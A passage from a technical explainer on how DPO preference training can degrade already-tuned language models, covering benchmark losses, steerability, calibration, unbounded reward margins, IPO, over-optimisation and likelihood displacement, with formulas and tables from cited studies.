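The team's GSM8K test put five worked examples before each question, and Meng and colleagues suggested that mismatched chat templates might also have contributed to the drop. A chat template is the set of markers that separates the user's words from the model's, and an Instruct model can do worse when a test leaves them out or uses different ones. Munjal and colleagues showed that changing the prompt format can even reverse the ranking of base and tuned models on GSM8K.

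In September 2024, after users had complained about the released SimPO models, the team ran a zero-shot test, in which the prompt contains no worked examples. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's GSM8K score fell from 78.5 to 57.4 after SimPO training with the new labels, so the drop was not limited to one prompt format. Its MMLU score fell from 61.7 to 54.9 in the same test, but had fallen by only half a point with five examples in the prompt. MMLU may therefore have seemed safe in the first table partly because of how the team asked the questions. The zero-shot test did not cover DPO, but DPO and SimPO had lowered GSM8K scores by similar amounts in the earlier test.

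### Do tuned models lose more than fresh ones?

After DPO, the Llama 3 Instruct model lost more accuracy on GSM8K than the fresh SFT model, while the Mistral Instruct model lost less than its fresh counterpart. For Llama 3, the Instruct model lost 18.88 points and the fresh model 7.65. For Mistral, the Instruct model lost 0.16 points, which is two problems out of 1,319, and the fresh model lost 6.37.

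The Instruct versions started with higher scores and so had more to lose, but the two families still differ when losses are measured as a share of the starting score. The Llama Instruct model lost 27% and the fresh one 17%, while the Mistral Instruct model lost 0.4% and the fresh one 23%. DPO also removed most of the advantage that Meta's own training had given the Llama Instruct model. On GSM8K, that model was 22 points ahead of the fresh one before DPO, but afterwards it was only 3.5 points above the fresh model's starting score.

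Neither comparison isolates the effect of earlier tuning. The fresh and Instruct models were trained on different answers with different labels, and the team selected the learning rate and β separately for each. The chat-template problem may also affect an Instruct model and a fresh SFT model differently. A fair test would train both models on the same preference pairs with the same settings.

In *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024), researchers at Mila, IBM Research and other institutions trained two base models and a tuned version of each on the same preference pairs, which came from two public datasets about helpfulness and harmlessness. The base models were Mistral-7B and LLaMA-1, and the tuned versions were Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna, a chat model built on LLaMA-1. The researchers used LoRA and QLoRA, which train a small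 set of added weights and leave the original ones frozen, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

The tuned models gained more from DPO than the base models did. After DPO on pairs about helpfulness, Mistral Instruct won 15.3% of AlpacaEval comparisons, compared with 8.1% after SFT on the same dataset. The base model won 3.6% after DPO and 7.1% after SFT. The researchers also used a classifier to score both models' responses to prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, with higher scores for less toxic responses. DPO on harmlessness pairs raised the Instruct model's score from 1.3 to 3.5 and lowered the base model's from 1.3 to −3.7. The researchers suggest that a base model is too weak to serve as its own reward model, and they recommend SFT before DPO.

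This result doesn't contradict the GSM8K losses, because the study had no dedicated mathematics test and its untuned models had no SFT, whereas Meng and colleagues had fine-tuned theirs before DPO. Mistral Instruct lost little on the abilities the study did measure, as in the other comparison. DPO on either kind of pair alone lowered MMLU by at most 0.6 points and BBH, a set of 23 hard reasoning tasks, by at most 0.3. Together the two studies suggest that earlier tuning alone doesn't make a model fragile under DPO, and that much depends on the model.

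### Tuned models that kept their abilities

The best evidence of this comes from Meng and colleagues themselves, who in September 2024 applied the relabelled recipe to Google's Gemma-2-9B-it, an instruction-tuned model. The model wrote up to five answers per prompt, and ArmoRM judged them. DPO raised AlpacaEval 2 from 51.1 to 67.8 and Arena-Hard from 40.8 to 58.9. Zero-shot GSM8K went from 87.4 to 88.5 and MMLU from 72.7 to 72.2. Chat scores rose about as much as Llama 3's had, but without the loss in mathematics. The team suspected that the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models differed in some underlying way and left the question to later work.

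In *THaLLE* (2024), a team at the Thai company KBTG trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct for the Chartered Financial Analyst exam, using LoRA and about 9,400 practice questions. In each pair, the chosen answer was the correct option with a correct explanation, and the rejected answer was a wrong option with faulty reasoning, mostly generated by the model itself. The team wrote that DPO worked on Llama 3 and had limited effect on Qwen2, but small studies of financial questions are often less informative than their summaries suggest.

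The scores hardly support that contrast:

| Test | Llama 3 Instruct | Qwen2 Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 mock exam (887 questions) | 54.2 → 55.8 | 57.4 → 58.9 |
| 2024 mock exam (360 questions) | 52.2 → 53.1 | 55.8 → 58.3 |
| Flare CFA (1,032 questions) | 63.9 → 64.9 | 68.3 → 68.7 |

Across the three tests, Llama 3 answered 28 more questions correctly after DPO, and Qwen2 answered 26 more. The team's verdict may reflect a comparison with SFT, which raised Qwen2's score by more than 9 points on each of the two mock exams. The study does show that DPO can slightly improve a tuned model at the skill covered by the preference pairs. All three tests were about finance, so the study doesn't show how DPO affects other abilities.

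DPO also raised the benchmark average of the 7B Olmo 3 checkpoint, whereas continued SFT had harmed it. Harm to tuned models is therefore far from universal, even among models from 2024.

### Losing the ability to take the other side

Mathematics scores and refusal rates fell in some studies, and researchers have recently measured less obvious losses, including in steerability, a model's ability to adopt a point of view when the user asks for it. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested the steerability of GPT-4.1 mini using OpenAI's own DPO service.

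Their questions came from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Each question has two reasonable answers, which represent opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions, for example individualism and collectivism. For each end of each dimension, the team trained a separate copy of the model, always marking the answer from that end as the better one. Each run used 219 questions in both answer orders, for a total of 438 pairs, and trained on all of them three times.

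The team then gave the model new questions and measured its default, meaning the side it chose without any instruction, and whether it could answer from either side when instructed. A question counted as steerable only if the model chose the requested answer for both sides.

Dierking and colleagues report β as the reciprocal of the value they gave to OpenAI's service, so a larger β in their figures means a weaker constraint keeping the model close to the reference model. In the original convention, their four settings were 2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05. Steerability stayed above 80% at 2, the tightest setting, but fell below 25% at 0.05, the loosest. The default moved almost entirely to the trained side at all four settings.

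The training was meant to shift the model's default, since every pair favoured the same side. The loss of steerability was a side effect, and it depended strongly on β. The most damaging setting is an ordinary one, as Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and Meng and colleagues searched from 0.01 to 0.1. The setting that largely preserved steerability is 20 times Rafailov and colleagues' default. But few developers would train a model three times over on a few hundred pairs that all favour one side, so the size of the loss may not carry over to a mixed dataset.

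Other training methods had the same effect as DPO. On Meta's Llama 3.1, SFT towards one side reduced steerability from 88% to 0.9%, and reinforcement learning also reduced it. Two results from the SFT runs suggest that the multiple-choice figures overstate the damage. When the models wrote answers in their own words, a judge rated how well they followed an instruction to take the untrained side. The rating fell from 6.28 to 5.12 on a seven-point scale, so the models still mostly complied. In the second result, training the damaged models only to recognise which answer matched which side returned multiple-choice steerability to 95%, while the default stayed on the trained side for 90% of questions. This experiment started from SFT models, so it doesn't establish that damage from DPO would be as easy to undo.

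### Knowing when an answer is wrong

A model can also become more accurate but worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) studied this in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning. They compared further training by SFT, DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on the same seven question sets.

For multiple-choice and yes-or-no tasks, the model's confidence was the probability it gave its selected answer. For GSM8K and the trivia sets, the model answered and was then asked whether its answer was correct. Its confidence was the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

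Two measures describe how good this confidence is. AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For example, a model that is 90% confident and right 70% of the time has a gap of 0.2.

| Average over seven tasks | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
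|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that DPO makes confidence less reliable, but calibration error, one of their two measures, improved. They attribute this to the gain in accuracy. That cannot be the whole explanation, because on TriviaQA the error dropped from 0.255 to 0.172 even though accuracy fell slightly, from 54.2% to 53.3%. The contrast with SFT is stronger, since SFT did much better on both measures when trained on the same chosen answers.

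Almost the entire fall in average AUROC came from GSM8K, where it dropped from 0.773 to 0.629. On the other six tasks, gains and losses nearly cancelled out. When the GSM8K answers were sorted into ten groups by confidence, accuracy before DPO rose from 76% in the least confident group to 99% in the most confident. After DPO, accuracy in the eight middle groups was between 93% and 95%, so over most of the range, higher confidence no longer meant an answer was more likely to be correct.

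The design of the pairs may have contributed. The run used a β of 0.05, and the rejected answers for GSM8K and TriviaQA were empty strings, so these pairs showed the model no faulty reasoning and rewarded it just for giving an answer. However, the team also included separate pairs in which the model had to judge its own answers, and TriviaQA's AUROC rose even with empty rejected answers, so they cannot be the only cause.

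DPO raised the model's GSM8K accuracy from 92.5% to 93.8% but made it considerably worse at flagging its wrong answers. Unlike the Llama 3 runs of 2024, this run trained on mathematics problems, with correct solutions that the model had written itself.

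## First explanation: nothing stops the reward margin from growing

The DPO loss falls whenever the reward margin grows, however large the margin already is. According to the first explanation, this damages tuned models because training keeps lowering the probability of rejected answers long after the model has learned the preference, and β no longer holds the model near its starting point. The argument comes from *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024), first posted in October 2023, five months after the DPO preprint. The paper also introduced identity preference optimisation (IPO), an alternative loss with a fixed target for the margin.

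### When one answer always wins

Under the RLHF objective, the best model multiplies the reference model's odds between two answers by $e^{\text{reward gap}/\beta}$. The Bradley–Terry model links the reward gap to $p$, the share of comparisons that the better answer wins. Together they give

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

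The last term is the distance the log-odds must move from the reference model:

| Share of comparisons won | Reward gap | Shift at β = 0.1 | Shift at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.4 | 14 | 1.4 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 46 | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 69 | 6.9 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | infinite |

A larger β shrinks any finite shift, but if one answer always wins, the reward gap is infinite, and so is the shift, whatever the value of β. The optimum then gives the losing answer a probability of zero. Azar and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty gets weaker as preferences become more certain.

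Few real preferences are unanimous, but a handful of labels can easily agree by chance. If 80% of people would prefer the first of two answers, three independent labels will all agree 52% of the time. Preference datasets for language models normally have one label per pair, which can't show any disagreement, and the same two long answers are hardly ever compared again. Nearly every preference therefore looks certain. In this example, one label in five would also favour the less popular answer, and DPO would then drive the probability of the more popular one towards zero.

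RLHF uses the same labels, and in theory its reward model should also learn infinite rewards. Azar and colleagues argue that this doesn't happen in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which leaves it underfitted. The language model then trains on finite rewards, so the KL penalty still works. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

Tuned models are especially exposed to this problem, because each new run also pushes apart the pairs that they already rank correctly.

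DPO widens the gap between the two answers mostly by making the rejected one less likely. Yang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Orthogonal Finetuning for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that the chosen answer's probability cannot exceed 1, while the rejected answer's can always get closer to 0. If the chosen answer starts at a log-probability of −40, it can add at most 40 to the gap, but the rejected answer's contribution has no limit. The team argues that the model then unlearns everything about the rejected answers, including good features such as the marker that ends an answer. They blame the suppression of this marker for the long answers that DPO-trained models tend to write.

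### The link to logistic regression

Statisticians have long known this behaviour from logistic regression, which predicts one of two outcomes from a weighted sum of features. Data are separable if some set of weights classifies every example correctly. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that the loss on separable data is positive for any finite weights and can approach zero only as the weights grow without limit. Doubling weights that separate the data always lowers the loss.

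In their 2024 study of over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues write DPO as a logistic regression whose weights are the log-ratios $\log\pi_\theta-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, one for each possible answer. Each preference pair becomes a list of features, with +1 for the chosen answer, −1 for the rejected answer and 0 for all others. The data are separable unless the preferences contradict each other, for example when A beats B in one pair and B beats A in another. If no answer appears in more than one pair, the preferences cannot contradict each other. A real network cannot set each log-ratio separately, so it may still fail to separate a large dataset in one pass of training.

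The growth is also slow. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that gradient descent on such problems approaches its limit only logarithmically. In DPO, a pair's weight in the gradient is close to $e^{-u}$ at a large margin $u$, so each further unit of margin takes about 2.7 times as long as the one before. For a single pair under plain gradient descent, reaching a margin of 10 takes about 145 times as long as reaching 5. No real run reaches the infinite optimum, so the practical effect depends on how far the margin grows before training ends.

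In ordinary classification, the growth can even be useful. Doubling all the weights leaves every decision unchanged, and Soudry and colleagues use their result to explain why continued training can help after training error reaches zero, even while validation loss rises. In DPO, however, the log-ratios determine the probabilities with which the model samples its answers. Doubling the log-ratios leaves the implicit ranking of each pair unchanged but gives a different language model.

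### A loss with a fixed target

Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which have no upper limit. The log-odds also give too much weight to small gains at high win rates, since raising a win rate from 99% to 99.33% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 60%. IPO uses the win rate itself, which cannot exceed 1, so an answer's reward is its chance of beating a random answer from the pool that supplies the pairs.

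Take a pool of two equally common answers, one of which always wins. Half the time the winner meets the other answer and wins, and half the time it meets a copy of itself, which counts as half a win. Its reward is therefore 3/4 and the loser's is 1/4. The reward gap is 1/2, and dividing by β gives the best shift in log-odds, $1/(2\beta)$. IPO trains towards this value with a squared loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right],\qquad h=\frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

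Here $h$ is the reward margin divided by β. It is also the log-ratio gap, meaning the chosen answer's $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ minus the rejected answer's. (Azar and colleagues write τ where this formula has β.) At β = 0.1, the target is a gap of 5:

| Log-ratio gap | DPO loss | DPO weight | IPO loss | Effect of IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 25 | widens the gap |
| 5 | 0.474 | 0.38 | 0 | none |
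| 15 | 0.201 | 0.18 | 100 | narrows the gap |
| 30 | 0.049 | 0.05 | 625 | narrows the gap |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 2,025 | narrows the gap |

The DPO gradient still has three-quarters of its initial weight at a gap of 5, where IPO stops. Widening the gap from 5 to 50 lowers the DPO loss from 0.474 to 0.007. A gap of 5 multiplies the odds between the two answers by about 150, and a gap of 50 by about 5 × 10²¹.

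With IPO, β also regains control over how far the model moves from the reference model. If the reference model gives two answers equal probability and one is always preferred, IPO's optimum gives the preferred answer a probability of 99.3% at β = 0.1 and 62% at β = 1. DPO's optimum gives it 100% in both cases.

With IPO's fixed target, a model can reach zero loss and still rank a pair wrongly. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* proves that this happens when the reference model favours the rejected answer by more than $1/(2\beta)$ in log-probability, which is 5 at β = 0.1. IPO also measures the change in the gap from the start of each run, as DPO does. A second run on the same pair would therefore widen the gap by another 5, so IPO limits how far each run moves the model but sets no limit on the total over several runs.

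Azar and colleagues tested both losses only on toy problems. In one, the model chose among three answers, A, B and C, and the data contained one comparison of each pair, in which A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. After 18,000 steps, DPO had put all the probability on A at every β, while IPO stayed close to the uniform starting point when β was large. These experiments confirm the algebra but don't show how far the margin grows in a language model, or whether the growth does harm.

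### Over-optimisation in language models

In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model to summarise Reddit posts, then trained it for one pass on 92,000 pairs of summaries. They compared DPO, IPO and SLiC, whose loss is $\max(0,1-u)$ for a reward margin of $u$. They used seven values of β with each loss to vary how far the model could move from the reference model. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset on 256 held-out posts.

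For all three losses, the win rate first rose with the KL divergence and then fell. The same happened within single runs. When β was small, most runs performed best after training on only 25% of the data, and then the win rate fell while the divergence kept rising. The 1B model moved furthest from its starting point, scored worst and over-optimised almost immediately.

The team fitted the curves with a formula that earlier researchers had found for RLHF:

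$$\text{win rate}\approx d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between settings, and the curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula, so the evidence that the curve rises and then falls is stronger than the evidence for its exact shape.

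IPO over-optimised less, as Azar and colleagues had predicted. It moved the models less far at the same β, and the 6.9B model showed little or no decline. SLiC's results fit the theory less well. Its loss is zero for any pair with a margin above 1, so it gives no incentive to increase the margin further, yet it performed much like DPO. One possible reason is that SLiC stops pushing a pair's margin up once it reaches the target, whereas IPO also pulls the margin back down if updates from other pairs have carried it too far.

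Rafailov and colleagues favour the broader explanation that the pairs cover so few possible answers that many different models fit them equally well, including some that give high probability to answers outside the data. In their toy experiments, IPO also moved probability onto such answers.

The usual training statistics, including the loss and implicit-reward accuracy, did not reveal the decline. Implicit-reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward, had little or no correlation with the win rate for DPO and SLiC. For IPO, the correlation was weakly positive, but only because larger models did better on both measures.

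Penalising long answers did not prevent over-optimisation in the 2.8B model and may have made it worse, so length was not the whole problem either.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, found the same pattern in a newer model, Llama-3.2-3B. At β = 0.01, DPO and most of the variants they tested peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined. Nguyen and colleagues explain this by expanding the loss around the start of training:

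$$-\log\sigma(u)\approx 0.693-\frac{u}{2}+\frac{u^2}{8}$$

The squared term resists further growth. The approximation has its minimum at a margin of 2, so DPO starts out much like a squared loss with that target. But the true loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the resemblance ends. Nguyen and colleagues add that the squared term acts as a KL penalty only if the answers in the pairs are typical of the current model. The restraint therefore weakens when it is most needed, because stored answers become less typical as the model moves away.

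All these models had been through SFT but not preference training, and both teams measured quality on the trained task. The results show that too much DPO can damage even the skill it is meant to improve, but not that unlimited margins cause the losses in mathematics or refusals in tuned models.

The evidence on other skills is mixed. *Orthogonal Finetuning for Direct Preference Optimization* describes a Llama-3-8B model trained on eight sets of common-sense questions until it stopped improving, then given preference training on general instructions. DPO lowered its average accuracy from 85.04% to 83.84%, while IPO left it at 85.09%. Some of the errors were in formatting, where the model gave the content of an option instead of naming the option. But in Meng and colleagues' tests, IPO lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's GSM8K score by 10 to 12 points, compared with 14 to 19 for DPO. IPO's fixed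 target may have reduced the damage on GSM8K, but most of it remained.

### Skill loss as the margin grows

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, November 2026) tracked several skills while the margin grew. Yuan fixed the hypotheses and tests in advance, which is unusual in this field. The study took a Qwen3.5-4B model fine-tuned on 862 examples about company filings and trained it further with LoRA on 549 preference pairs. In most pairs, the chosen answer was a long analysis and the rejected answer was a shortened version without the figures and dates. In the rest, the rejected answer called the wrong software tool.

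The loss was not vanilla DPO. Yuan divided each log-probability by the answer's length and added an SFT term that keeps the chosen answer likely:

$$m=\frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)}{|y_w|}-\frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)}{|y_l|},\qquad \mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(m)-\frac{\lambda}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

The β inside the implicit rewards $\hat r_\theta$ and the weight λ of the SFT term were both 0.5. Over 180 steps the margin $m$ grew to about 7, and at least 96% of it came from the falling probability of the rejected answers. Because the margin is per token, a value of 7 corresponds to a log-ratio gap of 14 for each token. The log-probability of a 100-token rejected answer would fall by about 1,400.

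The average margin was almost as large on held-out pairs (6.98) as on the training pairs (7.12), so the model was not overfitting in the usual sense of memorising its training data. The exact size of the margin is less certain, because Yuan trained with weights compressed to 4 bits, and when the same adapters ran on the uncompressed model, the margin was only about 3.

Yuan measured accuracy on three tasks with 160 questions each and averaged over eight runs:

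| Task | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting a company's ticker, filing section and date | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.55 |
| Writing a tool call | 98.75% | 95.23% | −3.52 |
| Routing a question to one of five categories | 93.75% | 63.59% | −30.16 |

The first change met the study's criterion for "no meaningful difference", an effect reliably within 5 points. The second narrowly missed it. Two of the eight runs repeated pilot experiments, but the six new ones led to the same conclusions.

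Yuan suggests that routing degraded most because its one-label answers look least like the long analyses that training favoured. The preference pairs covered neither routing nor extraction, yet routing degraded more, so missing training data can't be the whole reason. The study's three tasks are too few to establish the cause.

Routing accuracy did not fall steadily as the margin grew:

| Margin | Routing accuracy | Invalid labels | Valid but wrong labels |
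|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 85.2% | 0.1% | 14.8% |
| 1.09 | 81.6% | 0.7% | 17.7% |
| 3.12 | 58.7% | 19.6% | 21.7% |
| 5.13 | 62.6% | 13.3% | 24.1% |
| 6.73 | 63.6% | 10.6% | 25.8% |

Most of the damage had happened by the time the reward margin reached 3. After that, the margin more than doubled and accuracy recovered slightly. When accuracy was lowest, the model often invented labels in the right style, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". These became rarer later, while the share of valid but wrong labels kept rising.

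This pattern doesn't fit well with the simple form of the first explanation, under which larger margins should cause more damage. It suggests that early training, when the gradients are largest, matters more than the margin's unlimited growth afterwards. Yuan did not run IPO or a version without the SFT term, and does not attribute the damage to the push against rejected answers alone.

Exact-match scoring could also have made the results misleading. At a margin of about 3, extraction accuracy appeared to fall to 61.6%, but almost all the apparent errors were changes in format, such as "Item 1" instead of "1". Accuracy was 98.8% with a scorer that accepted both forms.

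### Is it enough to stop early or change the settings?

If the harm comes from a margin that grows too far, a developer could limit it by stopping sooner, raising β or lowering the learning rate. Azar and colleagues mention early stopping, and some evidence suggests that such adjustments can help. In Dierking and colleagues' experiments, a β of 2 preserved most of GPT-4.1 mini's steerability while still changing its default answers.

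Early stopping requires a signal for when to stop. The training loss and the implicit-reward accuracy are poor guides, as the 2024 study showed, and loss on held-out pairs is also unreliable. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), DPO's win rate rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped sharply for every model tested, and the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss was not the best. A developer can instead test the quality of the answers directly, but for a tuned model this means testing every skill worth keeping, including those the preference data doesn't cover.

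The best moment to stop can also differ between pairs and between skills. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) shows, in a simplified model that ignores word order, that training can drive the chosen answer's probability towards zero along with the rejected one's when the two answers are similar. Stopping early enough to avoid this may leave the model undertrained on pairs whose answers differ more. In Yuan's study, routing had lost 8.6 points after 20 steps, when the model had seen only 160 pairs. Yuan notes that part of this loss may come from starting at the full learning rate instead of increasing it gradually.

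Raising β has a less predictable effect than its role in the theory suggests. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* supposes that training effectively stops once the gradient falls below some threshold $\epsilon$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the log-ratio gap has size $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$, so the final gap is

$$h^*=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\epsilon}-1\right)\qquad\text{for }\beta>2\epsilon.$$

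With a threshold of 0.01, the gap is 0 at β = 0.02, about 28 at 0.05, 22 at 0.1 and 8 at 0.5. It rises with β at first, then falls by a smaller factor than β grows. The paper reports the same pattern for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an already tuned model, trained with plain gradient descent. The KL divergence also peaked at an intermediate β. Most DPO runs use optimisers that rescale the gradient, so the rise at small β may look different in practice.

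A β well above the peak keeps the model closer to its starting point, but it can also weaken the training. *Orthogonal Finetuning for Direct Preference Optimization* reports that raising β from 0.1 to 0.3 shortened the answers and reduced overfitting. The increase also lowered the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score from 10.75 to 7.95 for a Llama 3 model and from 10.19 to 9.27 for a Mistral model.

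Lowering the learning rate has much the same effect as stopping early. Under plain gradient descent with small steps, the margin depends mainly on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so training at half the rate for the same number of steps leaves the model roughly where it would have been halfway through the original run. Both changes prevent damage that occurs late in training, but they also limit how much the model learns.

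DPO can still help with the right settings. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) tried 16 combinations of β, learning rate and number of steps on customer-service agents. One combination improved performance on airline, retail and banking tasks. Another reduced the banking score to 0.01, and a third made the model lose much of its ability on airline and retail tasks. Neither the margin nor the preference accuracy was the best guide to which checkpoint to keep, because training could produce a large margin while suppressing behaviour that had previously been correct.

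## Second explanation: similar answers lose probability together

A language model computes the probabilities of similar answers from similar internal values, so an update that makes one less likely tends to make the others less likely too. When the chosen and rejected answers in a pair are alike, DPO can lower the probability of both, and the lost probability goes to other answers, which may not appear in the data. By early 2024, several teams had informally attributed this drop to similar pairs. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea into a theory and showed that DPO can make a tuned model refuse far fewer harmful requests even when every preference favours refusal.

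### Benign and catastrophic displacement

Razin and colleagues coined the term likelihood displacement for cases where training lowers the preference loss but leaves the chosen answers with a lower average log-probability than they had at the start. Outcome B in the earlier example is one such case.

Displacement is benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen answer, such as the same refusal in other words. It is catastrophic if they are much worse, such as compliance with a harmful request. Both terms refer to where the probability goes, not how much of it moves, and someone reading a training log can't tell the two cases apart.

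Earlier work had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, large datasets, answers with many tokens or the SFT phase before DPO. To rule these out, Razin and colleagues studied the simplest case, a single prompt with one-token answers.

### How "No" can lose to "Yes"

In its last step, a language model has condensed the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector $h$. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary has an output vector $w_z$ of the same length. The inner product $\langle w_z,h\rangle$, which is large when the two vectors point the same way, determines the token's probability:

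$$\pi_\theta(z\mid x)=\frac{e^{\langle w_z,h\rangle}}{\sum_{z'}e^{\langle w_{z'},h\rangle}}$$

For a single pair of tokens, the DPO gradient moves $h$ in the direction $w_{y_w}-w_{y_l}$, the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Every other token gains or loses probability depending on how closely its vector aligns with that direction.

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with the output vectors No = (1, 0), Never = (1, 1) and Yes = (−1, −1), and the model gives them probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05. The chosen answer is No and the rejected answer is Never. No minus Never is (0, −1), so training lowers the second coordinate of $h$. This leaves the inner product of $h$ with No unchanged, lowers the one with Never and raises the one with Yes.

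| Distance moved | No | Never | Yes | Ratio of No to Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 8.5 |
| 0.35 | 0.857 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 12 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 23 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 63 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.003 | 0.54 | 171 |

DPO's objective improves at every step because the ratio of No to Never keeps growing, but by the end the most likely answer is Yes. The probability of No rises slightly at first, because some of Never's probability moves to it. No starts to lose probability once Yes is more likely than Never, and it drops below its original 0.85 after a distance of about 0.69.

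The general theorem gives the rate at which the chosen token's log-probability changes during training:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)=c\Big[m-\big(1-\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\langle w_{y_w},w_{y_l}\rangle-\sum_{z\ne y_w,y_l}\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\,\langle w_z,\,w_{y_w}-w_{y_l}\rangle\Big]$$

The factor $c$ is positive and $m$ is never negative, so only the last two terms can lower the chosen token's probability. The first of these grows with the similarity between the chosen and rejected tokens, and the second grows when tokens that are already likely align with the direction of training. For the hidden vector's movement in the example, the bracket is 0.35 − 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.05 at the start and about −0.54 at a distance of 3.

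The example leaves out changes to the output vectors, which are also trained. Razin and colleagues prove that if the hidden vector stayed fixed and only the output vectors changed, the chosen token's probability could never fall. They use this result to argue against a rival explanation, the squeezing effect. In the example, if the hidden vector and output vectors trained at the same rate, the upward push from the output vectors would outweigh the fall. The theorem therefore identifies what pushes a chosen token's probability down, but whether that probability falls in a real network has to be measured.

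### The single-token experiments

Razin and colleagues used prompts that present a statement and ask whether the model would say it. They fine-tuned three models to give one-word replies, then ran DPO for 100 steps on one prompt at a time, with β set to 0.1. They repeated each experiment with ten prompts and discarded runs in which the loss rose at any step.

| Model | Chosen, rejected | Largest fall of the chosen token | Gaining tokens with a different meaning | Chosen token after 100 steps, compared with the start |
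|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes, No | 0.96 → 0.27 | none | +0.18 |
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes | rarely among the top three gainers |
| Gemma-2B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.77 | none | +0.71 |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah | +0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none | not among the top three gainers |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never | +0.86 |

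When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability went to harmless variants such as lower-case "yes", but when they had similar meanings, some of it went to tokens that meant something else, as in the worked example. The output vectors in Gemma-2B fit this pattern, as the difference between the vectors for No and Never has a length of only 0.16 along the vector for No and 3.14 at right angles to it.

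However, these falls overstate the overall change, because each is the largest drop between any two points of a run. In four of the six settings, the chosen token ended up more likely than at the start, so these runs don't meet the paper's definition of displacement. The shift to opposite meanings was also brief. In OLMo-1B, Yes had gained 0.40 in probability on average after five steps, but by step 25 that probability had moved to other spellings of "no".

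These experiments show that displacement can happen with a small dataset and short answers. It can also happen without an SFT phase, since the probability of chosen tokens fell in base models too. IPO didn't prevent it. In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.88 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose by 0.50 by step 25. But β was 0.01, which makes IPO's target log-ratio gap 50, so this didn't test a tight limit on the margin.

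### From single tokens to whole answers

For answers of any length, the same effect appears in the gradients. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls it gradient entanglement. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities and $u$ for the reward margin. After one small step of size $\eta$ on a single pair, the log-probabilities change by approximately

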